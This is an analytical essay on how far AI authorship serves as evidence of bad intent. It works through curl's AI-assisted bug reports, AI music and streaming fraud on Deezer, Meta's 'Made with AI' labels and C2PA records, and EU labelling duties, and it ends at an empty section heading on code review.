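The team judges a report by testing its claims, a procedure Stenberg (2025) describes in *From suspicion to published curl CVE*. Several members read the code, ask the reporter questions and run any reproducer, a small program or set of steps that should trigger the fault. If the fault is real, they work out what an attacker could do with it, agree on a severity and draft a fix. Most reports fail early, but this part alone can take from hours to several days.

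A reproducer used to be some evidence of effort because it was among the hardest parts of a reporter's work. Stenberg says producing one now takes "a prompt or two". It's still useful because the maintainers can run it, but its presence is weak evidence of how carefully the reporter worked.

*Copilot or Culprit?* (2026), a study of bug reports across open-source projects, supports this distinction. Reports were more often valid when AI had helped to reproduce the bug (an odds ratio of 2.25) or to diagnose it (1.42). If 15% of reports without AI-assisted reproduction were valid, an odds ratio of 2.25 would mean that about 28% of those with it were valid. There was no such association when AI had helped to write the report, which weakens the case for screening by prose style.

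The study also found that maintainers rejected 23.5% of AI-generated reproducers, compared with 5.1% of others. So a reproducer's origin can still be informative where some people write their own, but it would be a poor reason to reject one, because more than three-quarters of the AI-generated ones passed.

curl's current *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* does object to AI prose, but only because it takes so long to read. The policy asks reporters to explain the problem briefly in their own "human voice" and not to paste in a model's long explanation. A person who ignores this may still have found a real flaw, and the team has to check it.

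Reputation helps in some cases. Aisle has earned the team's trust through a long run of accurate findings, and Stenberg would like a system that considers how reporters have behaved towards other projects. Valsorda (2026), the former head of security for the Go programming language, argues in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* that models now match almost any security researcher, so the hard part is working out which findings are real. He thinks outsiders can't help with that unless the maintainers already trust them, and that a security inbox contains about as much noise as a model's raw output.

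In October 2026, GitHub began limiting how many private vulnerability reports an account can file in a day, while letting projects exempt people they trust (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026, *GitHub Slams the Brakes on Private Vulnerability Reports*). The limits reduce the volume of reports but don't test whether they are correct. They may also delay an honest newcomer who has found several flaws at once.

### The cost of good reports

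In 2025, three or four people each spent between half an hour and three hours on every security report. That is at least an hour and a half of work per report. One report in 20 was genuine, so the team spent at least 30 hours for every vulnerability found. Most of the seven team members did not work on curl full-time, and some may have had only three hours a week for it.

As the reports improved, the curl team wasted less time but had more work to do. Stenberg (2026) says in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* that better reports take longer to assess because the team can't dismiss them at a glance. When the team confirms a flaw, it also has to fix it, find out when it entered the code, and publish an advisory. By November 2026 the team had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year, nearly as many as the bounty had produced in almost seven years.

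Stenberg's slides quote an example from the company Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at 30 minutes each would cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan, not including the cost of any fixes.

In spring 2026, *The pressure* (2026) described more than one report a day, and Stenberg's wife had begun to worry about his working hours. The project then refused all vulnerability reports from 1 July to 3 August, a break it called the *curl summer of bliss* (2026). In *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026) and other posts from those months, Stenberg called the break possibly the project's best decision in a long while. He knew of no attacks resulting from it but acknowledged it was too early to be sure.

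The relief was temporary. In *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*, Stenberg said the project was receiving about ten new reports a day. Even at the lowest time per report from 2025, that would take 15 hours of work every day. From 26 October the project asked people to report flaws of low and medium severity in public, where anyone can help to assess them. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) accepts that attackers will learn of these flaws a little sooner, but says the team has to act to survive.

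The Linux kernel made a similar change and explicitly tied it to AI. Its rules send reports of bugs found by AI straight to the relevant maintainers instead of the private security list, and the reports must be concise and include a verified reproducer. Several people running similar tools had begun to report the same bug, which Tarreau said had never happened before. In May 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing list almost entirely unmanageable* quoted Torvalds, the kernel's creator, as saying that bugs found by AI are "pretty much by definition not secret". AI use still affects how the kernel handles a report, but only because other people with the same tools, including attackers, can probably find the bug too.

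## AI-generated music and streaming fraud on Deezer

For curl, AI assistance had a likelihood ratio of 1 by October 2026. On Deezer, a French music streaming service, machine authorship has a ratio of about 65 as a sign of streaming fraud, even though AI models now make about half of the new music uploaded there. The ratio is still high because few Deezer users choose to listen to the AI tracks.

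### How fake plays earn money

A streaming service keeps part of its subscription revenue and puts the rest into a royalty pool. Deezer's pool is 70% of subscriber revenue, according to The Star's *Deezer licenses AI music detection tool to French royalty agency Sacem* (2026). Many services divide the pool in proportion to streams, and a stream typically counts after 30 seconds. Streaming fraud means faking streams, usually with bots, to collect royalties or climb the charts.

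If a streaming service has a million subscribers who each pay €10 a month and play 500 tracks, and 70% of the revenue goes into the royalty pool, each play earns 1.4 cents. A bot account that starts a new track every 40 seconds, day and night, makes 64,800 plays a month and earns its owner about €900. The service would soon notice that account. A bot limited to 2,000 plays a month, as many as a keen listener might make, would be harder to notice and would still earn €28 from a €10 subscription.

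*Fraud-Proof Revenue Division on Subscription Platforms* (Ghosh, Neoh et al., 2025) describes the best-known case. In 2024, the FBI charged Michael Smith, an American musician, with using more than a thousand bot accounts to play hundreds of thousands of AI-made songs billions of times. Smith pleaded guilty in 2026, and the law firm Venable (2026) puts the fraudulent royalties at more than $8 million.

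Smith needed so many songs because a track that bots play over and over attracts attention. According to Musicology Now, a site run by the American Musicological Society, he spread the plays out to avoid penalties for looping. A billion plays across 200,000 songs is only 5,000 plays each. An AI music generator can cheaply produce that many songs, which is more than any band could record.

### Deezer's detector

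Deezer has run an AI-music detector on new uploads since January 2025. *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection* (Dugelay, Barand and colleagues, 2026), a paper with co-authors from Deezer, explains the kind of trace that such detectors use. Most music generators build a sound wave by repeatedly expanding a compressed version of it. This leaves small peaks of energy at predictable frequencies, which depend on the generator's design and not on the song. Detectors that rely on these peaks are much less accurate on altered audio.

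According to Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026), the company's own tool misses about two AI tracks in 1,000 and wrongly flags fewer than one human-made track in 10,000. On a day with 90,000 uploads of each kind, it would miss about 180 AI tracks and wrongly flag fewer than nine human-made ones. These error rates are hard to compare with other companies' because published accuracies depend on how each team ran its test (*ArtifactBench*, 2026).

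The tool looks for fully AI-generated tracks and doesn't usually flag songs in which a musician used AI for some elements. Deezer puts a visible tag on any album with at least one detected track, so a human-made song can carry the tag because of another track on the album. Deezer also keeps detected tracks out of its automatic recommendations and its editors' playlists. In *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, Wendel (2026) announced for the company that it plans to let users hide AI music from search results before the end of 2026.

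Deezer withholds payment for streams it considers fraudulent, whether a person or an AI made the track, so an AI tag doesn't by itself cost a musician any royalties.

### A likelihood ratio of about 65

In January 2026, Deezer (2026) reported that up to 85% of the streams of AI tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, compared with 8% of all streams. AI tracks drew 1% to 3% of all streams. If they drew 2%, then 10,000 streams break down as follows.

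| | Fraudulent streams | Genuine streams | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AI-generated tracks | 170 | 30 | 200 |
| Other tracks | 630 | 9,170 | 9,800 |
| Total | 800 | 9,200 | 10,000 |

AI tracks account for 170 of the 800 fraudulent streams, or 21%, and 30 of the 9,200 genuine ones, or 0.33%. These shares are m and b, counted in streams, and m divided by b gives a likelihood ratio of 65. The ratio is the same if the AI share is 1% or 3%, because m and b change in proportion.

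Machine authorship is a much less useful sign for finding most of the fraud. AI tracks account for about 11% of fraudulent streams if they draw 1% of all streams, and about 32% if they draw 3%. In either case, a service that deleted every AI track would leave at least two-thirds of the fraud in place.

Streaming fraud was common before AI music. *Stream manipulation* (2023), a study by France's national music centre (CNM), reports that Deezer classed 2.6% of its French streams as fake in 2021. *Streaming Fraud Statistics*, by the music-promotion company Dynamoi, gives Deezer's overall rate as 7%, a figure that dates from 2022. If that figure is comparable with the 8% for 2025, the rate has barely risen, and some fraudsters may have replaced other tracks with AI ones.

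### More uploads but few listeners

Deezer's *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026) traces the rise in the AI-generated share of daily uploads from 10% in January 2025. The table also draws on other announcements, including Deezer's *28% of all music delivered to streaming is now fully AI-generated* (2025).

| Date of report | AI tracks uploaded per day | Share of daily uploads | AI tracks' share of streams | Fraudulent share of AI streams |
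|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| January 2025 | 10,000 | 10% | – | – |
| September 2025 | 30,000 | 28% | 0.5% | up to 70% |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% | 1% to 3% | up to 85% |
| April 2026 | 75,000 | 44% | 1% to 3% | 85% |
| October 2026 | 90,000 | over 50% on peak days | 1% to 3% | up to 85% |

The reported share of AI-track plays that were fraudulent rose even as AI tracks became as ordinary as any others among uploads, so machine authorship did not lose its value as a sign of fraud. Genuine plays of AI tracks doubled from 0.15% of all streams on the September 2025 figures to 0.3% on the January 2026 figures, which put the total AI share at 2%. Fraudulent plays rose almost fivefold over the same period, from 0.35% of all streams to 1.7%.

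The rise from 70% to 85% may partly reflect how Deezer reports fraud. Both are "up to" figures for months in 2025, so a worse month may have replaced an earlier peak. The 85% in the last three rows also refers to 2025. As of October 2026, Deezer was still quoting it and had given no fraud share for 2026, although daily AI uploads had grown by half since January.

If fraud stayed as it is in the 10,000-stream example while genuine listening to AI music grew, the ratio would fall to 1 only when AI tracks made up 21% of genuine listening, the same share as of fraud. Genuine plays of AI tracks would have to grow about 65-fold, and AI tracks would then account for about a fifth of all streams. AI authorship would lose most of its strength as a sign of fraud long before then. If genuine plays of AI tracks grew tenfold, to 3% of all streams, the ratio would drop to 6.5 and only 36% of AI streams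 would be fraudulent.

People do listen to AI music, often without knowing it. Wendel (2026), in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*, reports that 57% of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. In the survey itself, 74% of music streaming users thought they had none. The 57% figure may still reflect little genuine listening, because one track in a large collection may get very few plays. If 57% of listeners each gave one play in 200 to AI tracks, and the rest gave none, AI music would make up less than 0.3% of their listening.

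### Doubts about the figures

The January announcement qualified the 85% figure with the words "depending on the month", which later announcements left out. A yearly average would be lower, and is the right figure to compare with the 8% for all streams. Deezer also decides which streams are fraudulent, and it benefits when the problem looks large because it sells its AI detector partly as a defence against fraud.

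Some fraud must also escape detection. In *Fake streams, real phenomenon*, Thiellay (2023), then president of CNM, was sure that the true level was well above what the services had detected, and recommended an outside audit of their methods. If most undetected fraud involves human-made music, the ratio is too high. The table uses some less favourable assumptions.

| Fraudulent share of AI streams | Fraudulent share of all streams | Likelihood ratio |
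|---:|---:|---:|
| 85% | 8% | 65 |
| 70% | 8% | 27 |
| 50% | 8% | 11.5 |
| 85% | 16% | 30 |
| 50% | 16% | 5 |

Even if Deezer misses half of all fraud and its 85% figure is far above the average, as in the last row, AI authorship is still a useful sign of fraud. The exact figure of 65 is unreliable, but it is fairly safe to conclude that AI tracks attract much more than their share of fraud.

In 2021, before its AI detector existed, Deezer's algorithms judged users by their behaviour. The company hasn't explained whether it now also uses the AI tag to decide which streams are fraudulent. If it does, treating the tag as a sign of fraud is less reliable, because the tag would partly determine which streams count as fraudulent.

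The comparison with all streams is also generous to the sign. Most AI tracks are new and obscure, and fraud was already concentrated on obscure tracks. CNM's figures imply that in 2021 about 4% of Deezer's French streams outside the 10,000 most popular tracks were fake, compared with 1% within them. A fairer test would compare AI tracks with other new songs by unknown artists. Suppose that 40% of the streams of such songs were fraudulent, and that AI tracks drew half the streams in this group. The ratio within the group would be only 3.4. (The 40% is invented, because Deezer hasn't published the real one.)

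Deezer's own policy also raises the ratio. Deezer keeps AI tracks out of recommendations, which removes one of the main ways real people would find them, while bots can still play whatever their owners choose. On a service that recommends AI tracks like any others, genuine plays could be several times as common and the ratio much lower. Other services that use Deezer's detector therefore can't assume that its 85% figure applies to them.

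### Streams, tracks and the people who upload them

Deezer claims that up to 85% of the streams of AI tracks are fraudulent, but news reports have misstated what the figure measures. Ross (2026), in *Deezer says it has demonetised 85% of all AI-generated music*, reported that Deezer had stopped payment on 85% of AI *tracks*. The Star wrote that Deezer had removed up to 85% of *fraudulent* AI streams, which would make the figure a measure of how much fraud the company catches.

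The share of tracks involved in fraud could be very different from the share of streams. If bots play one AI track 8,500 times and real people play 15 others 100 times each, 85% of the streams are fraudulent but only one track in 16 is involved. If fraudsters spread their plays thinly, the share of tracks would be higher. Deezer hasn't published that share, so a screener can't use the 85% as the chance that a new upload is part of a fraud.

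Most AI tracks uploaded to Deezer are never streamed, but the company says the main purpose of uploading them is fraud. That may be true, since a fraudster might upload thousands of songs and use only some. But unplayed tracks could also come from hobbyists who make songs with the AI music generator Suno and find no audience. There may be many hobbyists, even if they account for few plays.

A fraudulent stream also does not establish what the uploader intended. CNM notes that someone can manipulate a track's streams without the artist's consent, even to get a competitor removed from a chart or from the service. Thiellay adds that investigators can rarely identify who ordered the fake plays. Apple Music's *Protect yourself from stream manipulation* warns artists that companies selling extra plays often use bots and fake accounts. An inexperienced musician may believe such a company offers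 ordinary advertising.

In July 2026 Deezer announced that it would delete AI tracks used for fraud, along with any AI tracks that nobody had streamed for at least six months. The first rule could punish a musician for streams generated by a promoter's bots. The second also affects honest uploaders, and Deezer has made it harder for them to avoid by keeping their AI tracks out of recommendations. Deleting unused files may be a reasonable way to save money, but a lack of listeners is weak evidence of fraud.

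### Judging the listening

Streaming services can look for fraud directly in how accounts behave. CNM describes three approaches from 2021. Deezer scored each user on many criteria and, if the total looked fraudulent, removed all of that user's streams for the day. Spotify looked for odd patterns around a track or album, such as sudden jumps in plays, unusual locations or strange skipping. Qobuz, a smaller French service, looked for users who streamed for abnormally long periods or played one artist or label abnormally often. In France, they detected fraud shares of 2.6%, 1.1% and 1.6% respectively, but CNM warns against comparing the figures because the methods differ.

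Screening by listening behaviour makes mistakes too. Some people play one song all day, and Spotify's support staff didn't know how much looping would trigger a flag when a writer for Musicology Now asked them. Thiellay reports that Deezer classed 4.8% of ambient music streams as fake, compared with 0.7% for hip-hop. Ambient music may attract more fraud, but people also leave it playing while they sleep. Someone who falls asleep to an AI-made ambient track every night would look suspicious on both authorship and behaviour despite doing nothing wrong.

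Spotify's policy targets spam, impersonation and deception rather than AI use. Spotify removed more than 75 million spam tracks over 12 months, a figure that Venable cites without naming the company. It also fines those responsible for a track when too many of its streams look fraudulent. The policy lets honest musicians use AI and still covers fraudsters who record songs by hand. However, Spotify has to define and recognise spam, and an innocent artist can still be fined for streams generated by someone else's bots.

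Other services have rules about authorship itself. Paste Magazine's *Over half of new Deezer uploads are AI-generated* (2026) reports that Bandcamp bans AI-generated tracks and Tidal pays no royalties on them. A service may have good reasons for such a rule, such as supporting human musicians, but fraud alone would be a poor reason. If Deezer adopted Tidal's rule, it would stop paying for the 30 genuine streams of AI tracks in the 10,000-stream example. It already withholds payment for the 170 fraudulent ones, so it would save money only on AI-related fraud that it now fails to detect. The rule would not affect the 630 fraudulent streams of other tracks.

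Ghosh and colleagues propose that each subscriber's fee go only to the artists that subscriber played. A €10 bot account on the imaginary service could then earn back at most €7, however many tracks it played. They prove that this rule makes it unprofitable to create fake subscribers, and offer a variant that keeps the protection while making pay per stream more even. The service wouldn't need to know who or what had made a song. But the rule wouldn't stop fraudsters who break into other people's paid accounts, because they could collect up to €7 from each without paying a subscription.

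## Meta's "Made with AI" label and its replacement

Meta introduced its "Made with AI" label on Instagram and Facebook in May 2024. Users see only the label and have to decide for themselves whether it counts against the person who posted, whereas Deezer can compare its AI tags with listening data before it withholds money. At first, Meta could give a photographer who removed a speck of dust the same label as someone who had generated the whole picture.

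### A speck of dust

The label grew out of a dispute over an edited video of President Biden. In May 2023 a Facebook user posted a clip of him exchanging "I Voted" stickers with his granddaughter, looped to suggest inappropriate behaviour. Meta's *Labeling AI Content* says the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, agreed with Meta that the clip broke no rule because nobody had altered it with AI. The Board recommended labelling misleading AI-altered media instead of removing it.

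Meta then began labelling content when the person posting it disclosed AI use or Meta detected "industry standard AI image indicators". These indicators are metadata, information stored in the file alongside the picture, and Meta would not have found any in the Biden clip.

Photographers soon complained that the label was appearing on real photographs. For *This is What Makes Instagram Flag Your Photo as ‘Made With AI’* (2024), the photography site PetaPixel uploaded test images to find out why.

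| Image uploaded | Labelled "Made with AI"? |
|---|---|
| Film photo with a speck removed by Photoshop's Generative Fill | Yes |
| Photo retouched with Photoshop's older repair tools | No |
| Photo with a lamppost removed by Lightroom's Generative Remove | No |
| Photo edited with Photoshop's Sky Replacement | No |
| Image generated by DALL-E or Adobe Firefly | Yes |
| Image generated by the online version of Stable Diffusion | No |
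| Image generated by Meta's own tool | Yes |
| Screenshot of that image | No |

Generative Fill and Generative Remove both use Adobe's Firefly model, but only Generative Fill wrote the metadata that Meta looked for. The label therefore depended on which tool someone had used, and was a poor guide to how much of the picture AI had made.

Photographers also objected that the label suggested they had not really taken their photos. PetaPixel's *Instagram’s ‘Made With AI’ Tag is Inaccurate, Misleading, and Needs to Go* (2024) describes one set of labelled photos on which AI had been used only to remove graininess, a routine edit.

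Meta changed the wording to "AI info" in July 2024. Partnership on AI's *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback* summarises Meta's explanation that labels on minor edits had surprised many creators. But PetaPixel's *Instagram is Changing How It Labels AI Content, Again* (2024) pointed out that the new wording went on the same images as the old. That September, Meta made the label less prominent for edited images. According to a Meta help page, generated content carries the label on the post itself, while for edited content a reader has to open the post's menu to see it.

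Few people will look there, since few interact with the label even when it is in plain view. Over 29 days in October 2024, Meta counted more than a trillion displays of the label on Instagram and about 60 million actions, such as tapping it to learn more, or about six actions per 100,000 displays.

Complaints continued after the change. gen-ai.news' *Instagram's AI detection is a mess (again)* (2026) reports that in the weeks before September 2026, Instagram put an "AI Content" label on photos whose owners had only removed the background with the design program Canva, while leaving some generated images unlabeled.

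### What a signed record proves

Much of the metadata behind the label follows a standard called C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which Adobe co-founded. Adobe calls the records Content Credentials, and its *Content Credentials overview* compares them to a nutrition label.

1. When a camera saves a photo or a program exports an image, the software writes a list of statements about it. These can include the device, the date, the edits, and whether the image came from a camera or an AI model.
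2. The software calculates a hash of the picture data, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data, and adds it to the record.
3. The software signs the record with a secret key. The key normally belongs to the company behind the camera or program, not to the photographer. Google Photos, for instance, shows "Info by Google LLC" when Google provided the information.
4. If someone edits the picture in another program that supports the standard, that program adds a new signed record that refers to the earlier one.
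5. A website that receives the file recalculates the hash, checks the signature, and checks whether it trusts the signer.

If everything matches, the signer's product issued those statements, and nobody has changed them or the picture since. The statements may still be incomplete. For example, Google Photos shows "May have been edited by AI tools" when another app recorded an edit but not whether it involved AI.

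A valid record doesn't show that a post is true, because it covers only the picture, not the claim someone makes with it. A genuine photo of last year's flood passes every check when someone posts it as today's, although a reader who opened the record might notice the date. The record also doesn't show why someone made the image. An illustrator who generates a picture of a damaged house for a short story gets the same kind of record as a fraudster who uses the same image generator to fake one for an insurance claim.

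The record is also easy to lose. When PetaPixel's writer pasted the dust-free photo into a new document, the label disappeared, and taking a screenshot also removed it. The new file shows the same picture but no longer includes the date, the edits or the signer. A website can detect an altered record because the check in the last step fails, but it can't use that check to tell whether a file without a record has lost one, since most files never had one. Some AI companies also hide a watermark in the pixels, which can survive a screenshot.

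### Who removes the record

Deceivers have much more reason than honest people to remove the record of AI use from an image. Fstoppers' *Instagram's Optional AI Labels Are Worse Than No Labels at All*, an opinion piece on a photography site, describes tools and tutorials for deleting that record before uploading. The label then appears mostly on honest people's images, even if deceivers use AI more than anyone else.

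Suppose people post a million realistic images, of which 10,000 are deceptive. AI made 60% of the deceptive ones and 10% of the honest ones, so machine authorship has a likelihood ratio of 6 as a sign of deception. Now suppose deceivers strip the record from 90% of their AI images, while 60% of honest AI images keep theirs.

| | Deceptive images | Honest images |
|---|---:|---:|
| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 |
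| Made by AI | 6,000 | 99,000 |
| Made by AI and labelled | 600 | 59,400 |
| Labelled share of the total | 6% | 6% |

The label's ratio is exactly 1, although the ratio for authorship is still 6. If honest people kept 80% of their records, the label's ratio would be 0.75, and the label would be weak evidence of honesty.

The true shares are unknown. Many deceivers may be too careless to remove the records, like the scammers who left a model's comments in their emails, and honest people lose them by accident when they take screenshots. Meta has published only totals, without saying how many of the labeled items were harmful. In those 29 days of October 2024, people saw the label on more than 330 million items on Instagram and more than 360 million on Facebook. If a million of the Instagram items had been deceptive, 99.7% of the labels there would still have been on items that weren't.

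### Labels for how it was made and labels for harm

Much of the trouble with "Made with AI" came from using one label for two purposes. Six months before Meta introduced it, *Labeling AI-Generated Content* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2023) had distinguished process labels, which describe how someone made or edited an item, from harm labels, which warn that an item could mislead people, however it was made.

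The film photo with the missing speck qualifies for a very broad process label but not for a harm label. The Biden clip needed a harm label, and a process label about AI would have been false. A platform can apply process labels automatically wherever the metadata survives, but for a harm label someone has to judge the claim, which is slow and invites accusations of bias. A platform therefore has reason to prefer process labels and hope that readers treat them as harm labels.

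A process label also does nothing about content that is harmful even when everyone knows AI made it, such as realistic AI videos of child abuse. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* that Meta has repeatedly failed to remove such videos.

### How readers take the labels

The two kinds of label might still have the same effect if readers take "AI-generated" to mean "false". Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues tested this in *Labeling AI-generated media online* (2025), using two survey experiments with 7,579 Americans. Each participant saw one social media post with an AI-generated image that journalists or fact-checkers had found misleading. The post had either no label or one of several labels. Participants rated how likely they were to share or like the post, did an unrelated task, and then rated how much they believed its main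 claims.

In the first experiment, an "AI-Generated" label lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations. "Manipulated" lowered it by 0.27 and "False" by 0.23, though the gap between "False" and "AI-Generated" could be due to chance. These are small effects. If the answers roughly follow a bell curve, someone who saw the "AI-Generated" label would be more sceptical than someone who saw no label about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if the label had no effect.

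The second experiment included a label that combined the two messages, stating that AI had generated the image and that the image could mislead people. This label lowered belief by 0.34 standard deviations, the largest effect in either experiment. The combined effect was, if anything, slightly smaller than the sum of the two messages' separate effects.

Labels that mentioned only AI usually had little effect on whether people said they would share or like the post. A platform therefore can't count on such labels to slow the spread of a fake, though people may not behave as they say they would in a survey.

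Every image in these experiments was misleading, so participants were right to become more sceptical. Without honest images, the experiments couldn't show how a label affects people's response to one. Grover's benchmark had a similar limitation, since it included no true machine-written news on which to test a detector.

*People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain, using true and false headlines written by people or by AI. The "AI-generated" label lowered both the perceived accuracy of a headline and people's willingness to share it, whether or not the headline was true and whether or not AI had written it. Participants did not take the label to mean "false", but they trusted labeled headlines less because they assumed AI had written them entirely. An editor who used a model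 only to shorten a true headline would therefore lose credibility because readers would assume AI had written all of it.

Other experiments found different effects. In *It Works When It Works*, which used political images, labels made people think a person had played less of a part in making an image, even when the label was wrong. But the labels didn't change how true people thought the image was, or whether they said they would engage with it. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) found that labels didn't make messages less persuasive. Perhaps this is because readers can judge an argument without trusting its author, but have to take a headline on trust. An experiment described in The Debrief's *New Research Finds AI Labels Can Backfire, Making Misinformation Seem More Credible* found that an AI label made misinformation seem more credible and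 lowered trust in correct scientific information.

These studies give reason to doubt that readers will treat an AI label as neutral. They used different materials and questions, so they don't establish the size or even the direction of the effect.

Some scepticism about a labelled photograph is still justified, whatever the sender's motives. People treat a realistic photo as evidence that something happened, and a photo generated by a model isn't evidence of that. Having a model write a true headline doesn't weaken the evidence for it, because that evidence doesn't come from the wording. This difference is a good reason to label realistic images more readily than text.

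### What a missing label means

Readers who learn that AI images carry labels may start to trust images without them. The experiments by Wittenberg and colleagues couldn't measure this effect because each participant saw only one post. The million images give a rough idea of how much trust unlabeled images would deserve.

Of all the images, 10.5% are AI-made. Among the 940,000 without a label, the share falls to 4.8%, so a missing label is some evidence that a picture came from a camera, though not very safe to rely on. It is no evidence of good faith, because 1% of the unlabelled images are deceptive, the same share as among all the images.

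Since 2 December 2026, Meta has punished people for leaving the label off, according to KBY Technologies' *Instagram AI Label Rules*. Meta already required labels on realistic AI video and audio, and now also requires them on still images that someone "could reasonably mistake" for a real photo. Cartoons and minor edits, such as beauty filters, background blur and colour correction, are exempt. Meta stops recommending an unlabelled image to new viewers until its owner adds the label or wins a review, though existing followers can still see it. Accounts that repeatedly leave labels off can lose recommendations altogether. The label itself doesn't reduce an item's reach.

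This rule is better than the 2024 rule because it penalises concealment rather than AI use. Disclosure also has milder consequences than it did at curl, where admitting AI use brought extra questions. Suppose the rule leads honest people to label 95% of their AI images, while deceivers still label only 10% of theirs. That would leave 4,950 honest AI images and 5,400 deceptive ones without labels. Deceptive images would then make up 52% of unlabelled AI images, though only 5.7% of all AI images.

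Meta would have to find those images, however, and its detection relies on metadata. It will mostly catch people who left the metadata in place, many of whom forgot that an app had used AI. A detector that examined the picture itself could catch the others but would also flag some real photographs. If it caught 90% of the unlabelled AI images and wrongly flagged 1% of the images not made by AI, it would flag about 18,300 images. Nearly half would be ordinary photographs, and 27% would be deceptive.

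That could justify holding back a recommendation while someone checks, but not calling the owner a liar. Instagram accepts that its systems "may not always get this right" (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*).

Altay and Gilardi found that people were less willing to believe or share headlines labelled as AI-generated. If readers react the same way to labelled posts, honest creators still have a reason to leave the label off, even if Meta promises not to penalise those posts itself.

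### Reasons to label anyway

A label can be useful even if it reveals nothing about intent. Instagram says it introduced its new rule because people "want to know whether it was made with AI". Someone may want to know this about a portrait or a holiday photo without suspecting anyone. On this view, a label succeeds if it is accurate and readers understand it, even if they are no less likely to believe or share the content.

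Records can also help investigators trace a fake. Instagram's new notice to people about to post shows which signals Instagram found and, when available, which tool added them. If a dozen fake photos of one event carry records from the same program, an investigator knows which company to approach. The records won't identify the person who made the photos, and careful deceivers will have removed the records, but some deceivers leave them in.

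Researchers benefit too, because they can use labelled items to study how people use AI and to test detectors. But the sample leans towards people who follow the rules, so counting labels would underestimate how much AI content a platform holds and would probably make that content look more benign than it is.

The case for labeling AI content is strongest in a war, when realistic footage spreads faster than anyone can check it. The Oversight Board's *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* (2026) called on Meta to show the origin of media at scale, invest in better detection and write a separate set of rules for AI-generated content. It also asked Meta to respond promptly to deceptive AI content, a request that concerns the harm content does rather than how it was made.

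### The European duties

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, now requires both marks in the file and labels that people can see. Under Article 50, providers, who supply AI systems, must mark what their systems generate so that software can detect it. Deployers, who use the systems, must label deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) and AI-generated text on matters of public interest.

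These duties took effect on 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market by then had until 2 December to comply with the marking duty, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) explains. Meta's rule for still images also began on 2 December.

The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announced a voluntary code that sets out how companies can comply. The final version of 10 June followed drafts from December and March. According to the law firm Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), the final version drops some of the first draft's prescriptions but gives more detail on the technical requirements and what the labels should look like. Reed Smith, another law firm, says the code has since been formally judged adequate.

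None of these duties depends on bad intent. A museum that animates a dead painter's portrait may have to label the result, as a propagandist would. The Act's marking duty exempts tools that assist with standard editing, and its duty to label text doesn't apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A newspaper can therefore use a model to edit a true story without adding a label, which Altay and Gilardi's evidence suggests would make readers doubt the story.

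The law will probably make labels more common among companies that obey it. This should help readers who want to know how someone made a picture, but it will also make the label a weaker sign of deception.

### Certifying real photographs

In 2024, PetaPixel suggested that Instagram look for evidence that a photo was authentic and label it as such, instead of looking for evidence of AI. Platforms have begun to do this. Google's Pixel 10 phone records that a picture is "Media captured with a camera". YouTube has a "Captured with a camera" notice for videos whose secure metadata confirms their origin and shows that nobody has altered the sound or picture. Instagram now has a "camera capture" label, so far only for photos and videos taken with its own camera.

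This approach has the advantage of relying on honest photographers, who want to keep the certificate, rather than on people who would rather lose the record. Anyone who wants to deceive has to forge a signature or find a way around it, which is harder than taking a screenshot.

People can get around certification, though. They can photograph an AI image on a good screen, and the camera will correctly sign the result as a picture it took. They can also stage a scene or put a false caption on a real picture. Certification confirms how the file was produced but, like the AI label, doesn't show its purpose.

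How much a certificate reveals depends on how many honest people use one. Suppose that, in the same million images, 2% of the honest ones and 0.2% of the deceptive ones have a certificate.

| Honest images certified | Deceptive images certified | Deceptive share of certified images | Deceptive share of uncertified images |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 1.02% |
| 90% | 30% | 0.3% | 6.6% |

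In the first row, a certificate is good evidence of honesty, but the lack of one is almost no evidence of dishonesty. So Instagram is right to warn that a post without the camera label isn't necessarily AI-generated.

In the second row, nearly all honest images have a certificate, and an image without one is 6.6 times as likely to be deceptive as the average image. Moderators might then start treating a missing certificate as a warning sign. But 99,000 honest images would still lack one, compared with 7,000 deceptive images. The honest ones would come from people with old phones, people sharing screenshots or scans, and people in danger who had removed the certificate to hide their location. The beach photo that got a "Made with AI" label over a speck of dust would also lack a certificate, because its owner took it with a 35mm film camera, which can't sign images.

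Writing is harder to certify than photography because no device can verify a text's origin the way a camera can verify a photo's. A program could record every keystroke of an essay, but the writer might be copying a model's draft from another screen. Without such a recording, a "human-written" badge depends on the writer's word, and dishonest writers will claim it just as readily.

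## Code review and AI reviewers when most material is machine-written

A company that reviews its own programmers' code often knows which parts AI wrote without needing a detector or a signed certificate, because it supplies the AI tools and records their use. But in many companies AI now writes so much of the code that even a perfect record of what it wrote barely helps a reviewer choose what to check.

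Programmers usually submit a change to a product's code as a pull request, which a colleague reads before the change is merged into the product. Google said in April that AI generated 75% of its new code, up from 50% the previous fall (EconoTimes, *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*, 2026). The same article cites a survey in which technology professionals estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they contributed in 2025. Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, reports that AI agents, which carry out a task over many steps, opened more than 40% of the pull requests on GitHub in September, up from 17% in March.

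### When nearly every change is machine-made

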